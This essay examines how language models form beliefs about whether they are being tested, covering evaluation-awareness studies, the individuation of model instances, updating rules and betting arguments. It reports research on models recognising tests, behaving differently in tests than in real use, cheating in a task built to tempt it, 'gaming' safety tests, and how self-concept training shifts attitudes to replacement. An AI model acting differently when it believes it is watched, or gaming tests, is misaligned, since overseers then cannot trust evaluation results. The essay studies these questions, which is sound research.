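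*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tests this more stringently by comparing more sizes within a family. It covers 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. For each model, Manek found the layer where a probe worked best and asked the model directly to classify the same 400 prompts, half of them tests. Two checks gave no sign that the Qwen models had memorised these prompts. The table shows eight of the models, with depth running from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end.

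| Model | Best probe (AUROC) | Depth of best probe | Share correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
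| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |

Scores don't follow the power law in either family. As models get larger, scores rise and fall in the Qwen family and only fall in the Gemma family. The location of the signal does change with size in both families. It is near the end of the network in most of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest ones. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly and so have it available sooner. But in at least one case, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe is probably picking up vocabulary. That model has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is its first layer, and Manek took the activations before that layer had combined information from different words.

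The probe finds the strongest internal signal in Llama 3.2, the smallest of the 11 models, yet the model's answers are no better than guessing when it is asked directly. It also gave a usable answer only 60 per cent of the time. If a piece of information doesn't affect even the answer to a direct question, there is little reason to call it something the model believes.

### What developers reported in 2026

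Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety test results, included an analysis of the model's activations during behavioural tests. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary, Anthropic found signs in about 29 per cent of transcripts that the model privately considered it might be in a test. Of individual turns, 6.5 per cent showed internal signs of this without any mention in the text, 1.1 per cent mentioned it explicitly, and 9.4 per cent were unclear.

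*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, released later in the year, was 43 per cent of audit transcripts. It was 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic counts a transcript only if internal signs connect the idea of a test with a concrete choice the model made. The measure therefore combines a belief with its influence on behaviour, and cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how large that influence was or in which direction it went. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the effects on behaviour as modest so far, although the model's internal representations seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use.

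OpenAI measures something slightly different. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "verbalized metagaming" to mean written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. A model can reason like this without believing that it is in a test, since developers monitor real sessions too. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a passage from that model's card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that by June 2026 Chinese models had gone from almost none to near the American level within a few months.

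Nearly all these percentages come from tests alone. They measure how often a model recognises a test but not how often it mistakes a real session for one, so a model that always thought it was in a test would score 100 per cent. A study published in November 2026 by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, is more useful because it also covers real sessions. Infobae reports that it compared the same six models in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly similar real programming sessions. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the tests and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real sessions.

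This is also closer to a self-locating belief than a verdict on a transcript is, since the models were writing about their own situation. If one session in ten were a test, a model that wrote "this is a test" would be right between 21 and 67 per cent of the time, depending on which figures apply to it. Its credence that Eastfield is failing should then be between 0.30 and 0.71. It should not drop to 0, because the model could be wrong about being in a test.

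### Does the belief change other beliefs?

No published study appears to have tested whether a model's belief that it is in a test changes its other beliefs as probability theory requires. The answer affects how well test results predict what a model will do afterwards. Existing work mostly measures effects on behaviour, which can change either because the model's beliefs have changed or because it pursues different goals in a test than with a customer.

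Hsu and Arnesen's study offers a hint of a change in belief. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs where they correctly guessed that they were supposed to respect warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent of runs where they guessed that they were supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in the text. In the latter runs, the models may have inferred from being in a test that somebody had planted the warning to mislead them. This is the same kind of inference as the one about Eastfield, but with a mistaken premise about the evaluator. The study recorded how the models responded to the warnings, but not how likely they thought the warnings were to be genuine.

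In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative. The line also revealed what the evaluator was interested in, so the experiment can't separate the effect of believing that this is a test from the effect of a belief about what would count as success.

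Anthropic came closest to studying this question with Claude Opus 4.6. Its researchers suppressed the internal representations associated with evaluation awareness and then repeated several tests, including one of biological knowledge listed in the system card. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes the overall finding that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour and had limited effects on the other tests. One would expect limited effects on the biology test, because biological facts are the same in a test as anywhere else. But the score also depends on whether the model is willing to show what it knows, so it measures belief only indirectly.

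A direct study would measure a model's credences before and after it learns whether it is in a test or in deployment. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) uses a suitable method for a related question. A model chooses between two opposing statements or rates its agreement from 0 to 100, carries out a task, and then answers again. The paper also checks whether the model's actions change along with its answers. Researchers could give a model the message about Eastfield and the relevant frequencies, and see whether its credence starts near 0.81 and moves to about 0 or 0.9 when it learns where it is, while its answers about arithmetic stay the same. They could also use the example of light and heavy testing to see whether models reason more like thirders or double halfers, which nobody seems to have measured for this kind of evidence.

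The main obstacle would be how to inform the model. If researchers write "this is a test", the model has to decide whether to believe them, and it may play along without believing them. Researchers could instead change the model's activations, but they would then have to show that they had changed its belief about the session and not just made it less likely to use words connected with testing.

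## What counts as one agent when many instances share the same weights

In the examples of light and heavy testing, each session counted as one centre. Other choices can change the results. One set of weights can serve thousands of sessions, each session consists of thousands of separate computations, and the same recognisable character may appear in nearly all of them. Any rule that counts centres must specify whether the individual who might be in a test is the set of weights, the session, the single computation or the character.

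### Ten sessions or a hundred

Suppose a developer runs either 10 or 100 sessions today, with equal probability, and each session independently has a 1 in 10 chance of being a test. All the sessions start from the same text, so an instance can't tell which one it is in. It then learns "I am in a test" and nothing else. How confident should it be that there are 100 sessions?

Under Self Indication, the AI's credence that there are 100 sessions rather than 10 starts at 10/11, because 100 sessions contain ten times as many centres. It stays at 10/11 after the AI learns that its session is a test, because the expected number of tests is also ten times as high. Self Sampling gives 1/2 both times, since the expected share of tests is a tenth either way. Compartmentalized Conditionalization also starts at 1/2, but the credence then rises to about 0.61, because the probability that at least one session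 is a test is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65, with 10 sessions and almost exactly 1 with 100.

Suppose an engineer knows that session 7 takes place whether there are 10 sessions or 100, and she learns from the log that it is a test. The probability of this was 1/10 in either case, so her credence in 100 sessions should stay at 1/2. The instance may in fact be in session 7, but like Roger in Universe One, it doesn't know that. The last row of the table shows what happens if it finds out.

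| What the instance has learned | Self Indication | Self Sampling | Compartmentalized Conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "I am in a test" | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| "I am in session 7, and it is a test" | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Self Sampling's figure of 0.09 comes from the same reasoning as the Doomsday argument, on a smaller scale, because an instance is ten times as likely to be in session 7 if there are ten sessions rather than a hundred.

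Asking whether *this session* would have existed if there had been only ten might avoid the counting, but the answer depends on what makes a session in one world the same as a session in another. Suppose 100 users have sent different requests. The developer draws either ten requests or all 100 in random order, and numbers the sessions as it goes. If the number identifies a session across worlds, session 7 exists either way, so its existence is no evidence of how many sessions there are. If the request identifies it, the session had only a 1 in 10 chance of existing in the smaller world, so its existence raises the credence in 100 sessions from 1/2 to 10/11. Nothing about the session itself seems to favour one criterion over the other.

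The instance doesn't need a criterion for what counts as one agent if it treats its session number and the request as qualitative evidence. The probability that some session answers this request is 1/10 with ten sessions and 1 with a hundred, so learning this raises the probability of a hundred sessions from 1/2 to 10/11. The probability that session 7 answers it is 1/100 in both cases, so an instance that also learns it is session 7 should return to 1/2. Self Indication and Compartmentalized Conditionalization both give these figures.

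### Candidates for the unit

Philosophers use the term "individuation problem" for the question of which entity, if any, has a language model's mental states. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that the problem arises even for people who attribute such states to models only as a useful fiction. It includes the questions of whether one mind can span many simultaneous conversations and whether one mind lasts through a whole conversation.

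The weights hold the knowledge and skills that all sessions share, and they remain when a session ends. But Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we do not talk to an abstract model. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he has three reasons: a model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and when it does run, it behaves so differently across contexts that no one character fits it. The second reason matters most for updating, because something that doesn't change during a conversation can't learn during it that it is in a test.

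Hardware doesn't match conversations one to one. A data centre in New York may compute one reply in a conversation and a data centre in Texas the next, while a single chip works on many conversations at once. Chalmers therefore identifies the thing we talk to with a virtual entity tied to the conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which is real and lasts from one visit to the next although no single machine has to hold it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes the definition of a *thread* as a series of successors, where one instance is the successor of another if it receives the other's conversational history as its context.

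A thread can continue when a company switches models in the middle of a conversation, but Beckmann and Butlin think that the mind does not. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a forward pass, which is one run through all the model's layers. During each pass, the model stores numbers that later passes use to retrieve what earlier ones worked out. Researchers have found that Claude, asked to rhyme with "grab it", activates a representation of "rabbit" before it writes the first word of the new line, and the stored numbers carry this plan forward. A different model can't use those numbers, so it has to read the transcript afresh and might end the line with "habit" instead.

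The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even a conversation with one model is too loosely connected to contain a lasting subject. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next, and the impression of a persisting partner is an illusion. This makes the single forward pass a candidate for the agent. Congdon reaches a similar view by imagining a reply in which two different models alternate tokens. He expects the reply would still be coherent, though he has not tried it, and concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of a single token.

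Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by estimating how much information passes between steps. In Llama 3 70B, a Meta model much smaller than the leading ones, the step at token 101 draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This is a good reply to the claim that only the transcript connects the steps. It is a weaker reply to the claim that no *conscious* subject lasts from one step to the next, but a theory of updating doesn't need a conscious subject.

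The remaining candidate is the persona, a stable character with its own values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. One conversation can move a model from this persona to a very different one. Beckmann and Butlin got the open model Qwen 3 32B to adopt a character that claims to be conscious. They then altered the stored numbers for the model's own earlier words, leaving the text unchanged. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a "language model". So something inside the model, besides the text, helps maintain the persona.

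Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the view that each conversation with a model is a separate mind, along with two views that count minds by persona. On the first of these, each stretch of a conversation with a single persona is a mind. When the persona changes, the new mind starts with access to the previous one's thoughts, because the numbers the model has stored from the conversation carry over. On the second, a persona is one mind across all conversations with the model, so the same mind can believe something in one conversation and its opposite in another.

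Different purposes may call for different units. Someone concerned with welfare might look for stable preferences. A rule for credences applies to whatever has a single body of total evidence, which favours the conversation, because each forward pass can use all the earlier text in its own session but none from another. On this approach, we don't have to choose between the conversation and the forward pass, because the conversation is the individual in the centred world and the number of tokens so far gives the time, much as Beauty is one person who can be at various moments.

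### Counting again with other units

If only the weights count as an agent, each world has one centre, whether it contains 10 sessions or 100. "I am in a test" must then mean that at least one of the sessions is a test. All three rules give a credence of 0.61 that there are 100 sessions, since they disagree only about worlds with more than one centre.

The drawback of this agreement is that with 100 sessions, "I am in a test" and "I am in deployment" are both almost certainly true of the weights, and neither describes the session in progress. An instance that has just read about the failing plant at Eastfield needs to know whether *this* message comes from an evaluator. A centred world consists of a world, a time and an individual, so if the individual is in a hundred sessions at once, the triple can't represent the instance's uncertainty. Adding a fourth element for the session would make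 the session the unit again. A persona that spans all the sessions has the same problem.

Counting forward passes instead of sessions doesn't change the credence if all sessions are equally long. But suppose tests make up 10 per cent of sessions and are ten times as long as real ones. They then contain about 53 per cent of all passes, so an instance that knew only that it was at some pass might conclude that it was probably in a test. In practice, the instance can tell from the text roughly how far the session has gone. Each session that reaches a 300th token has exactly one pass there, so if all sessions get that far, the credence should return to 10 per cent.

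Training can affect what a model treats as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five open-weight models on five accounts of what "I" refers to, including the weights and the running instance. For each account they used 1,200 short dialogues that expressed no preferences or values. Before this training, the models treated an identical deployment elsewhere as themselves in fewer than 1 per cent of responses. The figure rose to 70 per cent for models trained to identify with their weights and was 0 for those trained to identify with the instance.

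The training also affected choices that did not appear in the dialogues. Models that identified with their weights approved of being replaced by an identical deployment in 74 per cent of decisions, but by an unrelated model in only 18 per cent. For the untrained models, the figures were 47 and 58 per cent.

It would be a mistake to decide what counts as one agent by asking the model, since 1,200 short dialogues can change its answer so much. But the results do suggest a practical problem. A model that identifies with its weights might interpret "you are in a test" as a claim about at least one of its sessions, and so draw different conclusions from a model that interprets it as a claim about the present session. Hao and Ho measured choices and statements about identity, but not credences.

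### Identical and differing contexts

Two instances with exactly the same context have the same evidence. If their contexts differ, each can describe itself without using "I", for example as the session that begins with a certain question about tax. Titelbaum's method requires this kind of substitute for "I". Such a description makes the rules easier to apply, but only if the instance knows how many sessions fit it on each hypothesis.

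Suppose the developer always uses the same ten prompts in the smaller run, one for each session. In the larger run, it might add 90 new prompts or use the original ten prompts ten times each. An instance reads a prompt it knows is one of the original ten, then learns that it is in a test.

| Larger run | Self Indication | Self Sampling | Compartmentalized Conditionalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 different prompts | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
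| Ten prompts, ten times each | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

When every prompt is different, the prompt identifies one session in each world, just as the number 7 did. The instance's uncertainty is superficial in Adlam's sense, and it should set its credences by the known chances. When prompts repeat, up to ten sessions fit the evidence in the larger run. The 0.87 comes from the probability that at least one session with this prompt is a test, which is 0.10 in the smaller run and about 0.65 in the larger. Instances that share a prompt are an everyday version of the duplicates that Thomas considered the most serious problem for his view.

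As in the example of light and heavy testing, the instances usually stop being duplicates soon after they begin to write, and under Compartmentalized Conditionalization the 0.87 then rises towards 0.91. If the developer removes the randomness from the model's choice of words or replays a saved transcript, the instances could still be duplicates after a million words, and the 0.87 would not rise in this way.

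Instances can also share information more completely than people can, since someone can copy one session's whole transcript into another's context. Should two instances that share all their information agree about the world? In *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief*, Caie defends the principle that there is some rational way of updating under which agents who have pooled all their information always agree about the world. He argues that, given a precise account of complete pooling, this principle rules out both the usual thirder and the usual halfer answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem.

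The conflict does not arise in every case. Suppose the developer was always going to let a supervising instance read one randomly chosen session. The supervisor learns nothing about the number of sessions by reading that one, so its credence in 100 sessions should be 1/2. The instance in that session starts at 10/11 under Self Indication. It then learns that the supervisor chose its session, which is ten times as likely with 10 sessions as with 100, so its credence returns to 1/2. The two agree because the instance accounts for how the supervisor came to read its session.

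### What makes a later state the successor of an earlier one

So far we have assigned credences to each centre from its present evidence. Conditionalization usually also connects an agent's new credences with its old ones, so it needs a way to identify whose old credences they are. Meacham calls the relation between the old and new centres *epistemic continuity*. He builds it from links between centres at neighbouring moments, where one is the epistemic successor of the other. He doesn't say what makes a centre a successor, though he is most attracted to ordinary personal identity and to something like the natural progression of a mind from one state to the next. The successor need not be the same individual. If a person splits in two, Meacham treats each resulting person as a successor.

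In the blog post *Belief update*, Schwarz uses successors to repair conditionalization. At each step, the agent first moves the credence of each centred world to its successor and then conditionalizes on the new evidence. A woman who is certain that it is a minute to midnight on 31 January moves all her credence to midnight on 1 February, so she no longer has to conditionalize on something she was certain was false.

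Schwarz contrasts this with rules under which the agent decides *afterwards* how far to move the old credences. Suppose you are about to go into a coma and are 90 per cent confident that it will last a week and 10 per cent confident that it will last a day. You know that your sense of time will be useless when you wake. When you do wake, your sense of time suggests a probability of 90 per cent for a day and 1 per cent for a week. If you use those figures to move your old credences and then take into account that you are awake, the odds of a day against a week are 0.1 × 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.01, or 10 to 1. You will be about 91 per cent confident that you slept for a day, when you should still be 90 per cent confident that you slept for a week.

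A language model faces something similar when a user leaves a conversation and comes back. No forward passes take place in the meantime, so the model has no sense of the gap. Under Schwarz's rule, it should keep its earlier expectations about how long the user would be away until it sees a date or some other clue.

The unit of time also matters. In the handout *Some Rational Constraints on Self-Locating Belief*, Dorr (2008) imagines someone who spends six seconds in a room with a digital clock. During either the first or the last second, a field makes everything in the room happen five times faster without anyone noticing. If Dorr's rule measured time by outside clocks, then on seeing the clock read five, the person would become much more confident that the field had been on for the first second. Dorr avoids this by measuring time as it passes for the person. For a language model, the natural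 equivalent is to count tokens, so that a faster server doesn't affect what the model should believe.

Dorr's rule treats earlier and later times symmetrically. Leaving aside adjustments for the passage of time, it says that for any hypothesis A,

Cr_later(A | earlier evidence) = Cr_earlier(A | later evidence).

This allows for lost evidence, because it compares the two credences after updating each on the evidence behind the other. It implies that Beauty's credence in heads, supposing it is Monday, should be 1/2. Heads is practically ruled out if it isn't Monday, and she can't be certain that it is, so her credence in heads on waking must be below 1/2.

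### When only the present evidence counts

Time-slice views do not use the idea of a successor. They hold that what an agent should believe at a given time depends only on its evidence at that time, and that its earlier self's beliefs have no more authority than another person's would. Sarah Moss has defended a view of this kind, and David Builes has applied one to self-locating belief.

Meacham discusses a case from Frank Arntzenius in which conditionalization seems to give the wrong credence. A fair coin decides whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains (heads) or by the sea (tails). If you go by the sea, the guardians replace your memory of the journey with a false memory of the mountains as you arrive. Suppose you go by the mountains. You are certain of heads on the way, but once you arrive, you would have the same memories whichever route you had taken. It therefore seems that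 your credence in heads should return to 1/2, but conditionalization keeps it at 1.

Meacham replies that this objection assumes rational requirements can depend only on what the agent can access now. Someone who sees conditionalization as a standard of coherence over time can reject that assumption. For those who accept it, he constructs another version of conditionalization. The agent averages the credences she would reach by conditionalizing from each set of earlier credences she might have had, weighted by how likely she now thinks it is that she had those earlier credences. In Shangri La, this alone doesn't constrain her credence in heads, so a further principle, such as deference to known chances, is needed to get 1/2.

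The time-slice approach has a clear advantage for a model that starts each session with no memory. A new session has no predecessor, and Meacham thinks conditionalization should not constrain an agent's first credences. Meacham may be right, but the instance still needs some credence that it is being tested, which can come only from its present evidence and a standing prior.

Within a session, the two approaches nearly coincide. A model's internal state after a thousand tokens depends on its weights and those tokens. If a company moves the conversation to another server, the new server usually recomputes that state from the transcript, and Beckmann and Butlin note that the result is almost exactly the same. So as long as the model keeps the whole transcript, its earlier state has no independent influence that could conflict with its present evidence. The approaches diverge if the company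 switches models or replaces the early part of the conversation with a summary.

A system that keeps memories between sessions usually stores them as notes, which it reads at the start of the next session. If a note records 80 per cent confidence that a supplier is honest, the system could treat that as its previous credence and update from there. But someone may have edited the note, or an earlier session may have based it on a document that an evaluator invented. The instance is then like a traveller in Shangri La who doesn't know how far to trust a memory. It does better to treat the note as evidence and compare how likely the note would be if the supplier were honest with how likely it would be if the supplier were not. When the notes are reliable, this gives the same answer as adopting the old credence.

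### Branches and mergers

Developers and users can also branch a conversation, for example by generating several continuations of the same text. Suppose an instance knows that after its fifth reply the developer will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, the developer sends the next message in the original conversation only. If it lands tails, the developer copies the conversation and sends that same message in both. How confident should an instance that reads this message be that the coin landed heads?

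An instance that will be copied if a fair coin lands tails has credence 1/2 in heads before the toss. Moving each centre's credence to its successor doesn't settle the credences after the toss, because the tails centre has two successors. If they share its credence, heads keeps 1/2 and each tails branch gets 1/4. An instance that then learns it is the original should raise its credence in heads to 2/3, which is Lewis's answer for Beauty when she learns it is Monday. If each successor instead gets the full amount and we rescale, heads falls to 1/3 and returns to 1/2 when the instance learns it is the original, which is Elga's answer. A third option, which double halfers take, is to keep the credence in each world fixed and divide it among the branches the instance could still be on. Agreeing on which branch continues which conversation therefore doesn't settle the disagreement over Sleeping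 Beauty.

Dorr's more general principle, Tolerant Uniformity, leaves some room for choice here. It uses relations that pair each stage of a person with at most one other stage, and requires equal prior weight for being at either end of a pair. Where personal identity is unclear, agents may rationally use different families of such relations. The handout mentions fission only as a heading, but we can apply the principle to the branched conversation. One relation could pair the conversation before the toss with the original branch, and another could pair it with the copy. An agent who uses both relations gives all three later centres equal weight, so heads gets 1/3. If the agent uses only the first, the principle does not constrain the copy's weight.

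A time-slice view doesn't require deciding which branch continues the earlier conversation, so it suits a system that developers can branch at any point. It still requires one of the three counting rules. Users often create the second branch by editing a message, so the two contexts differ and each instance can describe its own context.

Conversations can also merge, as when a new session starts from the records of two earlier ones. Meacham suggests that an agent with two predecessors should have a credence somewhere between those that conditionalization gives each of them. If these are 1/3 and 1/2, any credence from 1/3 to 1/2 is acceptable. But this range can be too narrow. Suppose two sessions start with a credence of 1/2 that a part is faulty, and each reads a different, independent inspection report that raises its credence to 0.9. Together, the reports support odds of 81 to 1, or a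 credence of about 0.99. Meacham's rule gives this answer only if each report counts as new evidence for the session that hadn't read it. It is simpler to combine all the evidence with a prior from before either session began.

### The weights as an ur-prior

That prior might seem to be the weights themselves. They stay the same while the model is in use, every instance has them, and an instance's context plays the part of its evidence. The proposal would be

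cr_instance(H) = ur_weights(H | context).

This avoids the need to find a predecessor for a new session or to decide which branch is the real continuation.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes how a model trained on text by people with different beliefs and aims learns a smoothed version of the whole distribution. At first, the model isn't committed to any one author's beliefs. As the context grows, it narrows down who the author might be, and the text that follows increasingly reflects one consistent set of opinions.

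But an ur-prior should be neutral, and the weights already reflect a great deal of evidence from training. A trained model can state the density of lead before it receives any information in the session. This does no harm for lasting facts about the world, because an agent ends up with the same credences whether it conditionalizes on the training evidence first and the context later or on both at once.

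The order does matter for self-locating evidence. Text from the training period may have taught the model which year it is or which model is the newest, and these beliefs can be false by the time anyone uses the model. An ur-prior would never have contained them. The model has to read such text as true when it was written, and then work out how much time has passed. It resembles someone waking from a long sleep with outdated certainties, the kind of agent ur-priors were introduced for.

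A model's learned credences may also already reflect the number of sessions. Suppose the developer ran 10 sessions a day on half of all past days and 100 a day on the other half. If it trains the model on a random sample of sessions, 10/11 of them will come from busy days, so a model that learns the frequencies correctly will have a credence of 10/11 that it is a busy day. If the developer instead picks days at random and takes one session from each, the model will learn 1/2. An instance that started with 10/11 and then applied Self Indication would count the sessions twice, raising its odds from 10:1 to 100:1, a credence of about 0.99. To use its learned credence as a prior, an instance would have to know whether the training sample gave equal weight to sessions or to days, and it is unlikely to know that.

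The other half of the analogy, which treats the context as evidence, also has problems. An instruction to play a villain is not evidence about chemistry or history. Yet Beckmann and Butlin cite findings that the direction in a model's activations that marks claims as true or false can depend on the model's persona. An ur-prior gives one answer for each body of evidence about the world. If changing the persona alone changes what the model treats as true, its weights contain something more like a collection of priors, and the context both helps to choose among them and supplies the evidence.

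## What betting arguments show when many instances decide alike

Deciding what counts as one agent does not tell us whether a world with more instances deserves more credence. Instances with the same weights and context tend to bet alike, so an instance needs a view about what its own choice implies for the others before it can turn its credences into a bet. This makes it harder to conclude that a credence is wrong because betting on it reliably loses money.

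According to causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act she expects to have the best effects. According to evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news, taking into account what it indicates about choices she can't influence.

### One ticket, several prices

Suppose a developer tosses a fair coin and runs one instance on heads, or two instances with identical contexts on tails. The developer offers each instance a ticket at price p that pays 1 if the coin landed tails. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) analyses the same bet for Sleeping Beauty.

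Suppose that only total winnings count. If every instance buys, the total falls by p on heads and rises by 2(1 − p) on tails, so the expected gain is

1/2 × (−p) + 1/2 × 2(1 − p) = 1 − 3p/2,

which is zero at p = 2/3. Anyone who could set the instances' policy before the toss would have them buy below that price and refuse above it.

An instance with a thirder's credence of 2/3 in tails gets this price by reasoning causally. It expects its own ticket to gain 2/3 × (1 − p) − 1/3 × p = 2/3 − p. An instance with a halfer's credence of 1/2 gets the same price by reasoning evidentially. If it buys, it expects any second instance to buy too, so tails brings in 2(1 − p), and its expected gain is again 1 − 3p/2.

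If an instance combines a credence of 2/3 with evidential reasoning, it counts the second instance twice, once in the credence and once in the winnings. It then calculates an expected gain of 2/3 × 2(1 − p) − 1/3 × p, which is positive for any price p below 0.8. Such instances will buy at 0.75 and lose an average of 0.125 per toss.

If average winnings per instance count instead, the best policy is to buy at any price below 1/2, because tails now brings only 1 − p. A thirder who reasons causally will also pay up to 1/2, even though it looks like a halfer's price, because she knows that on tails her ticket adds only half of 1 − p to the average. The table gives the highest price that each kind of reasoner will pay.

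| Reasoner | If total winnings count | If average winnings count |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who sets the policy before the toss | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Credence 2/3 in tails, causal | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Credence 1/2 in tails, evidential | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Credence 2/3 in tails, evidential | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Credence 1/2 in tails, causal | 0.50 | 0.33 |

An instance that pays up to 2/3 could have either credence, and so could one that stops at 1/2.

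### Pairing credences with decision theories

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes one that Christopher Hitchcock devised against halfers. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that gains 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At each awakening, he sells her a bet that gains 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. A halfer who reasons causally considers each bet fair and would want them at a slightly better price. But she loses 5 whichever way the coin lands, because on tails she buys the second bet twice.

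Draper and Pust pointed out in 2008 that a halfer who reasons evidentially avoids the loss. On waking, she assumes that she makes the same choice at every awakening, so she compares a gain of 10 on heads with a loss of 20 on tails and declines the bet.

In 2010, Briggs proved that this holds generally. Let cr(W) be a halfer's credence in world W, N the number of awakenings there, and X what one bet gains there. An evidential halfer multiplies the gain by N, since she expects to bet the same way N times. A causal thirder leaves the gain alone, but her credence in W is already proportional to cr(W) × N. Both therefore accept a bet exactly when

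Σ cr(W) × N × X > 0,

and neither is open to a Dutch book. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) considers the same two pairings for games in which a player forgets earlier moves.

Briggs also constructed a Dutch book against thirders who reason evidentially. In one version, the Sunday bet gains 17 on heads and loses 14 on tails, and the bet at each awakening loses 19 on heads and gains 6 on tails. On waking, the evidential thirder gives tails a probability of 2/3 and counts the gain of 6 twice, so she expects to gain 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19, or about 1.67. She accepts both bets and loses 2 however the coin lands.

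A Dutch book is evidence of irrationality only if the bookmaker knows no more than the person betting. Hitchcock illustrated this with a Dutch book against thirders that works only if the bookmaker makes his second offer on Monday and never on Tuesday. If Beauty knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday, and she refuses. An evaluator who offers a bet to only some instances gives them information in the same way.

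### Instances that are alike but not identical

Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every awakening. Conitzer drops this assumption. In his example, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not remember Monday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. A bookmaker offers her one bet on Sunday, and another whenever she wakes in a white or black room.

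| Second coin | Sunday bet | Bet in each white or black room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24, once | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9, twice | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Of the four equally likely results of the two coins, she can rule out the one that gives a black room on Monday and a grey room on Tuesday. Two of the other three count as "opposite", so her credence in "opposite" should be 2/3, and halfers and thirders agree on this. If she reasons causally, she expects to lose 2 on the bet, since 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, and refuses it. If she reasons evidentially, she assumes that she would also buy in a black room, expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, and accepts. She would have accepted the Sunday bet under either theory, so the evidential reasoner is certain to lose 2 overall.

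Her mistake comes from a biased selection of cases. Buying in a black room loses money only if Monday is black and Tuesday is grey, the one result that a white room rules out. She therefore counts the gains from buying in black rooms but never the losses.

Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss, in which two people wake in separate rooms and share an account. This could easily describe two instances working for one company, with prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. An evidential reasoner could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence of what she would do in a black one, but this is hard to believe if the colour doesn't influence how she decides. Conitzer notes that the argument still works if she is only 99 per cent confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms.

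### When a wrong belief pays

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, warns against inferring beliefs from payoffs. This warning applies to the argument so far, which may seem to favour thirders who reason causally. In his example, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives 200 if she never presses Right, 300 if she does so once, nothing if twice and 100 if three times. She assumes that she makes the same choice on the other two occasions. Whether those presses are both Left or both Right, pressing Right this time gains her 100. She therefore presses Right every time and ends up with 100, although she would have received 200 by always pressing Left.

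Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. Heads leads to the same game, while tails leads to three awakenings, with 100 for each press of Left. With the correct credence of 99 per cent in heads, she still presses Right and would average 99. If she mistakenly gave tails 99 per cent, she would press Left and average 201, but the larger payoff would not make that credence correct.

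The problem disappears in what Conitzer calls additive games, where the amount each choice adds to the payoff doesn't depend on the other choices, and no choice affects later awakenings or what Beauty knows during them. He proves that a causal thirder always maximises her expected payout in such games, while a causal halfer sometimes does not. The ticket is additive, but much of what instances do together is not. For example, if several instances notice the same fault and one report is enough, the value of each report depends on whether the others also send one.

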